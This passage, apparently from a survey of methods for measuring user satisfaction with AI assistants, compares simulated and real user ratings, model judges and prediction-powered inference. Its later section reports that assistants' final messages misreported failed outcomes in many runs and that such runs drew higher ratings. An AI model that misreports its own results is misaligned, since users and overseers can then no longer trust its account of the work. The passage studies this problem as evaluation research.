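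Li and colleagues conclude that the scores measure distinct facets of one underlying quality, but a judge that based all seven scores on a single impression of each conversation would produce the same alpha. There is reason to suspect this happened to some extent. One of the seven scores, the overall experience, is defined as a summary of the others, so it has to correlate with them. The judge was also shown the expected sequence of calls every time, and may have lowered every score for a run that departed from it.

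However, the scores didn't all change by the same amount. With the history, Gemini's score for overall experience rose by 0.80 points, while its score for staying with the user's intent rose by only 0.13. This is weak evidence that the scores measure different things, because the intent score started at 4.67 and had little room to rise. A better test would move one confirmation request in a good conversation to an awkward moment and change nothing else. If all seven scores fell, they would be measuring one impression. Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to treat the seven scores as one measurement.

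A third check measured how much the judges' scores changed when they scored the same conversations again. Across 20 repeats on five conversations, the average variation was at most 2.23% for any judge, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores didn't vary at all. Low variation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would also be consistent.

Only the comparison with human ratings tests whether the models' scores are right. Five volunteers rated 20 conversations by the same criteria without seeing the models' scores. The rank correlation between the volunteers' average and the models' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.78. It was highest for mental effort and was 0.75 for the match with the user's preference. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 conversations. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.78 for the lowest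 correlation and 0.52 to 0.91 for the highest. Another limitation is that the volunteers were rating conversations they had not taken part in, in which GPT-4.1 played the user.

### Yes-or-no checks for each stage of the work

A score of 3 for coherence gives a developer little to fix. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, instead had a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each stage of the assistant's work. Their protocol has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

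- Understanding is the share of the assistant's intermediate steps that fit what the user has asked for so far.
- Tool use compares the total number of calls, C_T, with the number of failed ones, C_F, as (C_T − C_F) / (C_T + C_F).
- Relevance is the share of the database entries in the assistant's replies that fit the user's needs.
- Policy is the share of the applicable rules that the assistant followed throughout the conversation.
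- Completion is the benchmark's own measure of task success.

The protocol is easier to audit than a general impression because each "no" refers to a particular step or rule, which a developer can look up to see whether the model was right. Kim and colleagues intend the formula for tool use to penalise excessive calls, but an assistant with no failures scores 1 whether it makes 3 calls or 300. With two failures, even pointless extra calls raise its score, from 0.67 for 10 calls to 0.82 for 20.

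Kim and colleagues also tested whether the average of the five parts predicts what people like. Sixteen graduate-level participants read pairs of conversations and picked the more satisfactory one. In the first comparison, two assistants had the same completion rate (0.26) but different averages (0.64 and 0.56), and participants tended to prefer the assistant with the higher average. In the second, the averages were equal (0.64) but the completion rates were 0.36 and 0.15, and they tended to prefer the assistant that completed more. Both results were statistically significant.

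This supports measuring process and result together, but each comparison involved only one pair of assistants, so some other difference between them, such as writing style, could explain the preference. Each participant also judged three pairs per comparison, so the answers were not all independent.

The protocol doesn't account for individual users' preferences, so it would mark an assistant the same way for Ana and Ben. A tester could fix this at the policy stage by adding "ask before paying" to Ana's rules and "don't ask" to Ben's. That would combine the narrow questions of *PIPA* with the individual preferences of *PrefIx*.

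### How simulated users differ from real ones

Checks on the assistant's work rely on the simulated user following its instructions. Kim and colleagues read 50 conversations from the airline tasks of *τ-bench* and found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, had departed from its instructions in 11 of them. It gave information too early, contradicted its instructions, left out details or misread them. Some of these departures did not make the task fail, so a tester who looked only at failed tasks would have missed them.

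A simulated user can also follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations between 146 people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which language models with invented profiles played the user. All the conversations were about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning.

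| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a message (tokens) | 37 | 178 |
| Gave no feedback on the answers | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Were polite rather than neutral | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Gave the top rating for practical usefulness | 59.1% | 99.7% |

The human users talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. The human users also had a wider range of tasks. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the answers each group received rather than from how each group judged them.

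A second comparison avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues had outside annotators rate the simulated conversations too. The annotators gave 82.8% of the conversations the top mark for practical usefulness, while the simulated users had given it to 99.7%. For meal planning, the annotators gave 52% of the conversations the lowest mark for variety, meaning the assistant had offered only one option. The simulated users gave that mark to 0.3%. The simulated users' ratings were so close to the maximum that a tester could hardly use them to tell a good assistant from a mediocre one.

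The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench*, played by the newer GPT-5.6-terra with detailed profiles, gave much less generous ratings. A wider spread of ratings makes comparisons possible, but it doesn't show that the low ratings went to the runs that deserved them.

Real users may not complain when an assistant violates their preferences, which is a separate problem for tests of memory. Ana may stop using the assistant without ever mentioning that she dislikes unapproved payments. A simulation in which every violation draws a complaint therefore probably overstates how quickly an assistant could learn in practice. In MemPABench, the assistants learned little even though the user's reactions almost always conveyed the preference.

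Real users also caught more invented facts, plausibly because they asked for specific things such as a weather forecast or a link to a course. If so, an assistant can look more truthful in simulation than it will in use. Part of the gap may also come from who did the rating, since real users flagged errors in their own conversations, while annotators flagged them in the simulated ones.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues describe two more recent comparisons, both involving assistants that carry out tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated users of *τ-bench* with 451 people. The simulated users had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more detail in their first message. An assistant that rarely asks questions will do better with users who supply every detail at the start than with people who don't. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya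 and colleagues found that simulated users can misjudge an assistant's performance for speakers of some dialects. This error would not show up in an average over all users.

### Rating from inside and outside the conversation

For *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues compared the simulated user's own rating with that of an outside model judge. The judge saw the user's profile, the original instruction, the whole conversation and everything the assistant did, but on tasks that change a website, its rating separated successful from failed runs little better than chance. Its AUC (area under the curve), the same random-pairing measure used above, was 56%, against 62% for the simulated user's rating on delivery. For information tasks, the judge's rating had a correlation of 0.33 with the score, against 0.59 for the simulated user's.

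A judge of good service should rate highly the runs that stopped at the user's request, so a low figure isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. But these runs, which were at least 138 of the 800 failures, explain only a little of the low figure. Even if the judge rated each of them exactly like a success, the figure for the remaining failures would be about 57%. On the original requests, which had no user profile, the judge reached only 65%.

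The two human annotators rated 990 outputs from 22 of the tasks. The table gives each annotator's exact agreement with the automated ratings, and the weighted κ. Weighted κ corrects for chance agreement, like the κ in PARADISE, and also penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Automated rating | Exact agreement | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, on delivery | 37.5% and 37.3% | 0.37 and 0.44 |
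| Simulated user, after checking | 32.1% and 36.4% | 0.33 and 0.30 |
| Outside judge, on delivery | 48.6% and 58.2% | 0.52 and 0.60 |

The annotators' delivery scores were within one point of the simulated user's on about 79% of outputs. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because someone who always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5.

The outside judge agreed better with the annotators, while the simulated user better predicted task success. Li and colleagues explain that the annotators and the judge both rate the conversation from outside, whereas the simulated user rates it against the full need it was given. This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't show which rating is closer to a real user's, since neither annotator had made the requests. Li and colleagues also don't report how well the two annotators' satisfaction ratings agreed with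 each other, so it is hard to tell whether a κ of 0.6 is near the limit for this task or far below it.

The models were more reliable on narrow questions. The annotators agreed with the model 86% and 88% of the time on whether the assistant had met a given requirement, with κ of 0.72 and 0.75. High raw agreement can still be misleading. One annotator agreed with the model 84.7% of the time on whether the user had mentioned a requirement, but κ was only 0.20. The model had answered "yes" for most requirements, so two careless raters who usually said "yes" would also have agreed often.

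### Judges that know how a person rates

It is easier to rate an answer on a user's behalf after seeing that user's other ratings. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* against the right standard, the ratings that real users gave to answers in their own conversations. The data cover 90 people and 6,474 answers, and come from the same collection of human conversations about trips, meals, presents and learning.

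Their judge works in three stages. First, a language model reads the person's ratings and complaints from three of the four subjects. It notes how generously the person rates, what lifts an answer from a 3 to a 4, and what lifts it from a 4 to a 5. Next, the judge uses these notes to rate answers on the fourth subject. Finally, a program ranks the judge's scores for that person and adjusts them to match the person's usual mix of ratings. If Ana has given a 5 to one answer in five, the top fifth of the scores become 5s.

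The table compares this judge with some simpler methods. F1, where 1 is perfect, measures how well a method finds the answers that users rated 3 or lower. It combines the share of those answers that the method flags with the share of flagged answers that users did rate 3 or lower.

| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with a general rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
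| Same user's rating of a similar earlier answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Model judge with notes on the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Among the judges given no information about the user, the general rubric in the table had the highest correlation. Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier answer did better, even though that method never assesses the new answer. Much of the correlation therefore probably reflects which users give high ratings and which give low ones. The notes add more when the aim is to find bad answers. Calculating the correlation separately for each user would show whether the judge distinguishes the answers that pleased Ana from those that didn't, and not only that Ana is stricter than Ben.

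Even the best correlation, 0.36, is modest and accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B. Replacing it with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised the weighted κ from 0.34 to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Without any notes or adjustment, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07.

When a tester compares assistants, a terrible one would receive as many 5s as an excellent one if the last stage adjusted each assistant's scores separately to Ana's usual mix. Wang and colleagues use the judge to compare seven newer models, and they avoid this problem by adjusting all the models' scores against a common reference. Each model writes one reply at a fixed point in an old conversation, which then ends, so the method can't reward an assistant for asking a question that leads to a better result later. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for screening models before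 a study with real users, not as a replacement for one.

### What to demand of a simulated score

None of these studies provides all the evidence that would justify treating a simulated rating as an estimate of real satisfaction. A reader can reasonably ask for at least the following:

- Real users rate their own runs on the same kind of task, at the same moment as the simulated users. A hundred conversations, each from a different person, would be a reasonable start. If the correlation came out at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.
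- The report compares that correlation with two others. One is for a second person who reads the same record, which gives an idea of how well any outsider could do. The other is for a method that just repeats each user's average past rating, which any useful judge should beat.
- The ratings respond to a planted fault. Given two runs that end with the same ticket, simulated Ana should mark down the one in which the assistant paid without asking, and simulated Ben should not. Real people with those preferences should react the same way.
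- Simulated and real users put the assistants in the same order, at least where the evaluator wants to claim that one is better. Simulated ratings can be too high across the board and still pass this test.
- The conclusion holds when a different model plays the user or the judge, preferably one unrelated to the assistants under test.
- The evaluator reports the results separately for groups that the simulation may misrepresent, such as speakers of different dialects or people who write very short requests.

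A score without this evidence can still help a developer find faults. If simulated Ana complains about a payment, the developer can open the record and see whether the assistant asked first.

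## Collecting and analysing ratings from real users

Simulated ratings need checking against real ones, but most real users never rate anything. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes PULSE, a method designed for this situation. The researchers tried it on OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant, with over 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. The models they compared are now old, so the study's method is more useful than its rankings.

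### When to ask, and who answers

PULSE shows a one-line rating request in the chat after each *work segment*, and the user can give one to five stars. A work segment starts when the user sends a command and ends when the assistant stops working. If a user rates several segments in a session, the session's rating is the average of those ratings.

Asking users for a rating as soon as the assistant finishes a task avoids interrupting the work and ties the rating to that task. But users haven't yet had time to check the result, so testers who care about errors that surface later, such as a wrong surname on a ticket, have to ask again once users have had that time.

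Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and these 1,747 ratings averaged 4.07 stars. Based on these ratings alone, the average across all sessions could be anywhere from about 1.15, if every unrated session would have received one star, to about 4.95, if every one would have received five. Any narrower estimate assumes that the users who gave ratings resemble those who didn't.

Chen and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing rated and unrated sessions on 15 features. Only the number of messages differed much, with raters sending more. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.32, which means that a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The ratings therefore underrepresent people who stop after two messages, whether they gave up or got what they wanted.

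### Predicting the missing ratings

PULSE uses the 15 features to predict how users would have rated the sessions they left unrated. Two are the tone and number of the user's messages. Another eight are the type of task and seven possible faults in the assistant's work, such as misunderstanding the user, ignoring an instruction, testing too little or adding features nobody asked for. The last five record whether the session included certain commands of Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Pushing code to a shared repository, for instance, suggests that the user thought it was worth keeping.

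A program reads six of these features from the log. A language model judges the other nine from the user's messages alone, so it can detect a fault only if those messages reveal it. Chen and colleagues then trained several standard prediction models on the rated sessions. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.29), but more strongly than the guesses of language models that read the whole session.

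Treating such predictions as ratings would be a mistake. PULSE instead uses them to adjust the average of the real ratings, with a technique called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions).

Suppose the real ratings average 4.10, and the model predicts an average of 3.85 for the unrated sessions and 4.00 for the rated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is

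4.10 + 0.5 × (3.85 − 4.00) = 4.025.

The rated sessions may, by chance, have been slightly easier than the rest. The predictions indicate how much easier, and λ sets how much weight to give them. When there are many more unrated than rated sessions, the best λ is close to the slope of a line fitted to predict real ratings from predicted ones. In that case, a best λ of 0.5 means that sessions with a predicted rating one star higher have real ratings about half a star higher.

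### Biased predictions and unrepresentative raters

If a predictor is always half a star too high, the estimate doesn't change. In the example, the predictor's averages would be 4.35 and 4.50 instead of 3.85 and 4.00, but the difference would still be −0.15 and the estimate would still be 4.025. If the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be, the best λ is half as large. If they carry no information about the ratings, the best λ is zero, which leaves the plain average of the ratings.

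Unrepresentative raters are a much worse problem. If half of 1,000 sessions are with users who would give a 5 and half are with users who would give a 3, the true average is 4.0. But if 8% of the happy users respond and 2% of the unhappy ones do, the tester gets 40 fives and 10 threes, which average 4.6. A predictor that can't distinguish the two groups gives both the same predictions, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 4.6. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would only narrow the interval around 4.6.

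Even with a better predictor, PULSE can undercorrect for lasting differences between raters and non-raters. Suppose the 0.15 gap in the first example reflects such a difference and the predictor measures it exactly. The tester should then subtract nearly all of the gap, giving about 3.95. PULSE would subtract only half, because it chooses λ to reduce random noise, on the assumption that no lasting difference exists.

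The usual remedy for uneven response rates is to weight the ratings. Suppose half of all sessions are short and half are long. Users rate 2% of the short sessions, with an average rating of 3.6, and 8% of the long ones, with an average of 4.2. The unweighted average is 4.08 because four-fifths of the ratings come from long sessions. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions lowers the average to 3.9. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe methods that combine such weights with predictions. They also warn that these approaches fail when the decision to respond depends on the rating the user would have given. For example, if unhappy users in short sessions are less likely to rate than happy ones, the weighted average is still too high.

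The only direct way to find out how users who don't leave ratings would rate an assistant is to follow up with a small random sample of them, perhaps offering payment, until most have answered. Two hundred such answers could be more informative than thousands of voluntary ones.

Comparing ratings between versions is safer than relying on one version's average, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out. The bias may not cancel if one version changes who responds. In PULSE, people sent about 30% fewer messages with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and sessions with few messages are less likely to get a rating. The two models' ratings may therefore come from different kinds of user. A tester should at least report the response rate for each version.

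### How much the predictions can narrow the interval

Chen and colleagues report that the predictions made their confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29 between predictions and ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unrated sessions are plentiful, predictions multiply the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is that correlation. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a correlation of 0.29 should narrow it by about 4%. Narrowing it by 40% would take a correlation of 0.8.

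The results for the three kinds of prediction model suggest what went wrong.

| Prediction model | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing | Reported narrowing in four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.9% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.7% | 1.0% to 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.3% | 5.5% to 65% |

Logistic regression, which is too simple to memorise its training data, performs about as the formula predicts. The random forest, which can memorise a great deal of its training data, far exceeds the prediction. The correlation of 0.29 comes from cross-validation, in which the model predicts only ratings it wasn't trained on. If the forest in the final estimate had been trained on the ratings it was correcting, its errors on the rated sessions would look tiny, and the formula would rely on an accuracy far higher than the real one.

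Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and found in a test on house prices that it makes intervals too narrow. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), assumes a model "fit on separate data" for the same reason. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to the model fitting some experiments' sessions better than others. That may explain part of it, but a 65% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.94 in that experiment, so double-dipping seems the more likely cause. Testers can avoid double-dipping by splitting the rated sessions into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four.

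Predictions can even make the estimate worse when ratings are very scarce, because the tester has to estimate λ from the same few ratings. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that predictions help only if their correlation with the ratings exceeds a minimum. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues give this minimum as 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of ratings. A predictor with a correlation of 0.29 therefore needs at least 14 ratings to help.

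For most teams, the number of ratings matters much more than the predictor. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, a tester needs about 565 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 stars. At a response rate of 5%, collecting them takes about 11,300 sessions per version. A predictor as good as PULSE's would reduce the number of ratings needed per version from about 565 to about 517.

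### What moved the ratings

Chen and colleagues ran A/B tests, in which some sessions get one version of the assistant and others get another. They changed the language model twice, showed or hid the assistant's plan, and changed how much of a long session the assistant keeps before condensing it. The table gives the change in ratings with 95% intervals.

| Change | Ratings alone | With predictions |
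|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Plan hidden to plan shown | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Longer memory before condensing | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

In their summary, they give the effect of changing the model as 6 to 8%, slightly above the 5.0% and 6.9% in these results. Seven percent of the average rating would be nearly 0.3 stars.

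With ratings alone, only the drop from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 is statistically significant. The other two results are significant only because the predictions narrowed their intervals. If the predictions had shrunk the interval for the plan by 4% instead of 65%, it would probably still include zero.

The drop with GPT-5 occurred even though it beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks. Users preferred Claude on four of the seven corresponding types of task. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark, but users rated it 17.9% lower.

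Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark differences and the rating differences as anti-correlated, but give the correlation as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with seven pairs of numbers the 95% interval around −0.18 runs from about −0.82 to 0.66. The lower rating itself, rather than this correlation, is the evidence that benchmarks can mislead.

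### Does process matter less than the model?

From these results, Chen and colleagues conclude that users are more sensitive to the choice of language model than to the design of the software around it. The study doesn't support the further conclusion that process preferences are a minor concern.

The effects overlap, since on ratings alone, showing the plan had a larger effect (5.3%) than upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4 (3.9%). The memory setting, one of the two design changes, isn't about process in the user's sense, because few users would notice when the assistant condenses its notes.

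Changing the model changes when the assistant stops, how much it explains and how it responds to correction, as well as how often it succeeds. GPT-5 did better on nearly every test of success but still got lower ratings, so something other than benchmark success probably explains the ratings, and how it worked with people is an obvious candidate.

An average over all users can't show how much ratings would improve if the assistant adapted its process to each user. Suppose seeing the plan raises ratings by 10% for half of users, who like to follow the work, and lowers them by 4% for the other half, who find it distracting. The average effect is 3%, about what PULSE found. Showing the plan only to people who want it would raise the average rating by 5% without lowering anyone's.

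To test whether showing a plan affects ratings differently for users who want to see one and users who don't, a researcher could ask people their preference beforehand, then show or hide the plan at random within each group. Estimating the difference between the two groups' effects as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many ratings. Comparing each user's own ratings with and without a plan would take fewer ratings, but only 12.75% of PULSE's raters rated more than one session.

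### Edits, interruptions and approvals

With so few ratings, it is tempting to read satisfaction from what people do. PULSE shows the danger. Messages fell by about 30% with GPT-5, which users rated lower, and by about 30% when the assistant showed its plan, which users seem to have rated higher. Some people may have given up on GPT-5, while the plan may have spared others a round of corrections. The count is the same in both cases. (Chen and colleagues' text describes the plan as increasing messages and reads this as engagement, but their table shows a decrease.)

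Counting users' complaints is no more reliable. All seven faults that the language model checked for were less common in GPT-5's sessions. For example, signs of a misunderstood request fell from 27.7% to 18.1%. A tester who relied on these figures would have concluded that GPT-5 served people better. GPT-5 may have made fewer mistakes, but the language model was given only users' messages, and people who leave early write fewer complaints.

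The amount of an assistant's work that users keep is a more concrete signal. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. About 59% of the code that assistants wrote ended up in the users' saved versions. The share was 65% when the assistant wrote practically everything and 56% when the person also wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share may reflect better work or less scrutiny. Their security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in sessions where the assistant wrote practically everything as in sessions where the person also wrote code.

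Users pushed back or interrupted in about half of all turns, but a model judge still gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. These results are compatible because correcting an assistant is a normal part of working with one. The most common type of user in this dataset had a stable goal and carefully corrected details.

Pushback is a more useful measure when it is carefully defined. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the person says the assistant got something wrong, stops it before it has finished, changes course because of what it did, or asks a question that casts doubt on one of its choices. Giving the next step, answering a question or adding information the assistant couldn't have had does not count. The coder judges by what the person wrote and what the assistant had just done, not by tone alone. Under this rule, "Why did you pay already?"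 is pushback from Ana, but "My new passport number is on its way" isn't.

Interruptions also need careful interpretation, because they may reflect how users supervise the assistant as well as how frustrated they are. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding assistant Claude Code, new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Over the same span of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the assistant act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the assistant run and step in when needed. But people who reach hundreds of sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay, so following the same users over time would be a better test.

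Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped an assistant that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% don't imply bad service, because the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements.

Approvals may be the weakest signal of all. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of the assistant's plans. Approving a plan is therefore better evidence of what a user wants than granting a permission request, which is very little evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval, with a safety check, the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Since then, a user who approves nothing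 by hand may never have opened the settings, rather than having chosen automatic approval.

Abandonment is hard to measure because abandoned sessions are often missing from the data. The average success score in *SWE-chat* was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

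### Dislikes and repeated questions

Chat assistants usually have like and dislike buttons, but few people press them. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 real interactions with a popular Chinese assistant. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, they found only 65 dislikes, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question, 4,773 of users rephrasing one, and 199 open complaints.

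The common signals are ambiguous. Someone may repeat a question because the answer was bad or because they want a second version, and may share an answer because they admired it or to complain about it. Hong and colleagues also flag "skimming", when the user sends the next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. A user who reads only the line with the booking reference would often trigger this rule while being content with the answer. To reduce such errors, Hong and colleagues derived their rules from what users did around explicit dislikes, and had a language model check each match.

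Researchers can also use real users' reactions to train a better judge model. All 26 general models in the study judged answers too positively. The most accurate of them, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the answers that users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had disliked. A model trained on about 17,000 real likes and dislikes correctly identified 82.1% of the liked answers and 72.4% of the disliked ones.

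Those figures come from a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers. In ordinary use, bad answers are rarer. If one answer in 20 displeases the user, the trained model will correctly flag 3.6% of all answers and wrongly flag 17%, so fewer than one flag in five will be right. That accuracy is good enough for choosing conversations to read, but not for counting dissatisfied users. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a like or dislike doesn't show why the user was satisfied.

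People differ in how they use the buttons, too. The sequel *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts users by their last 30 days of feedback into types such as silent, critical and lenient. Silent and light users are the most common. Its test cases all come from sessions that drew explicit negative feedback, but only 11.5% of the cases contain a complaint in words. A dislike from someone who dislikes everything means less than one from a user who normally approves, so testers should compare each person's reactions with their past feedback where it is available.

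### A short questionnaire

A few direct questions can separate Ana's complaint about the payment from a complaint about the ticket, which a star rating or dislike button cannot do. Usability researchers have several standard questionnaires, two of which are summarised in *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written design critiques unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. The After-Scenario Questionnaire covers satisfaction with completing the task, the time it took and the supporting information. The System Usability Scale covers perceived usability, consistency and confidence, among other things. These questionnaires are good for measuring effort, but they were designed for software that waits for the user to act, so they help little in judging whether an assistant should have acted alone. The following questions address that.

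| Part | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | How satisfied are you with how the assistant handled this task? | 1 to 5 |
| Result | Is the result what you wanted? | 1 to 5, or "can't tell yet" |
| Process | Did the assistant check with you as often as you wanted? | −2 (far too rarely) to +2 (far too often) |
| Risk | Did it take the risks you would have taken with your money, data or plans? | −2 (far too cautious) to +2 (far too risky) |
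| Effort | How much work was this for you, including checking and corrections? | 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal) |
| Comment | What should it have done differently, if anything? | Free text |

The overall question comes first so that the other questions don't influence the answer. The process question here is about confirmation, so a tester studying explanations or progress updates would need to replace it with a question about those. The result question is worth repeating a day or a week later, when users who answered "can't tell yet" should be able to judge the result.

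After the original rebooking, Ana might answer 5 for the result and −2 for the process, while Ben would answer 5 and 0. If the assistant asked two questions before paying, Ana might answer 0 for the process and Ben +2. The sign of a process score shows which way to change the assistant for that user, which a low score on a scale from 1 to 5 wouldn't show.

If an assistant checks too rarely for half its users and too often for the other half, their ratings can average 0, the same result as if every user thought it checked the right amount. Testers should therefore report the shares of users who answered below, at and above 0. Adding the ratings for all the parts into one score would again raise the problem of whose weights to use.

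Asking users six questions after every task would soon drive them away. One solution is to ask everyone the overall question and one of the others, chosen at random. The tester still gets answers to every question from a random subset of those who respond. But the tester can't compare one person's answers on process and risk, so a smaller paid group should answer all six questions.

A satisfied user, like a model judge, may rate everything highly without considering each part separately. The planted-fault test for simulated ratings also works for ratings from real users. For example, volunteers could use play money in a test shop and get the same product from an assistant that either asks before paying or doesn't. Their ratings of the process should differ between the two versions, while their ratings of the result should stay the same.

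### Surveys of brands

Companies and journalists often cite a different measure, users' satisfaction with a product as a whole. Such surveys can rank different products first. In YouGov's UK data for March to July 2026, Claude had the highest net satisfaction among current and former users, at 56.2, compared with 46.5 for Gemini and 46.0 for ChatGPT (TechRadar, *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*). The American Customer Satisfaction Index put Gemini first with 76 out of 100, followed by Copilot with 74 and Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each (McIntyre, 2026, *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey*). When YouGov (2026) looked at which assistant people in the UK preferred to use, ChatGPT came first with 30.0%, ahead of Alexa with 12.7%.

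These results don't contradict each other, since the surveys asked different people different questions. They also don't help much with choosing an assistant for a particular job. Ana, for example, couldn't use these scores to find out which assistant asks before it spends her money. When people rate a brand, their answers reflect many different tasks, as well as price, reputation and habit. People also choose which product they use. In the American survey, users who pay for ChatGPT gave it 80, compared with 73 overall. The paid version may be better, but people who like a product are also more willing to pay for it.

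Brand surveys reach former users, whom ratings inside a product miss. If an assistant drove away all its dissatisfied users, its average star rating would rise. In YouGov's data, ChatGPT's satisfaction score was 63.7 points higher among current users than among former ones.

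## When satisfied users have been badly served

Even if every user rated every task honestly, the ratings could mislead. Users may not know that a task failed, or may misjudge how much the assistant helped. Developers may have trained the assistant to earn high ratings. People also sometimes like help that harms them later.

### Failures the user can't see

If Ana's payment fails and the assistant tells her the booking went through, she will probably be pleased until she looks for her ticket. An assistant that admitted the failure might get a lower rating, even though the result is the same.

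In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues compared the assistant's final message with what had happened. Among runs that scored lower than the original request, the message did not match the outcome in 45% of information tasks and 26% of tasks that change a website. For the website tasks, they also compared the ratings of runs with accurate and inaccurate messages, using the 205 failed runs that remained after they excluded those that had stopped at the user's request.

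| Final message | Runs | Rating on delivery | Judged done on delivery | Rating after checking | Judged done after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Accurate | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction, but the false messages may not have caused it. If users were more satisfied because they believed the messages, the gap should have mostly disappeared once they saw the site's real state. Instead, both groups' ratings fell by about 0.8 points, and the misreported runs' lead only narrowed from 0.34 to 0.32 points. Perhaps assistants misreport more often when they have nearly finished, and users prefer a nearly finished task to one that has barely started. The simulated users may also have stuck close to their first rating.

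The share of runs judged done does fit the deception explanation slightly better, since it fell by 22 points for misreported runs and 17 for accurate ones. But the samples are small. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 14-point gap on delivery would extend from about 0 to 28 points.

A tester could measure how much an assistant gains in ratings by misreporting a failure. For each failed run, the tester would write two final messages, one true and one false, show them to different raters with everything else the same, and compare the ratings.

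### Benefits the user misjudges

A user who checks the result carefully may still not know how much time the assistant saved, because they never see how long the task would have taken without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared work done with and without AI in a randomised trial in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's abstract. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

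Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) later reported that the developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, meaning they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

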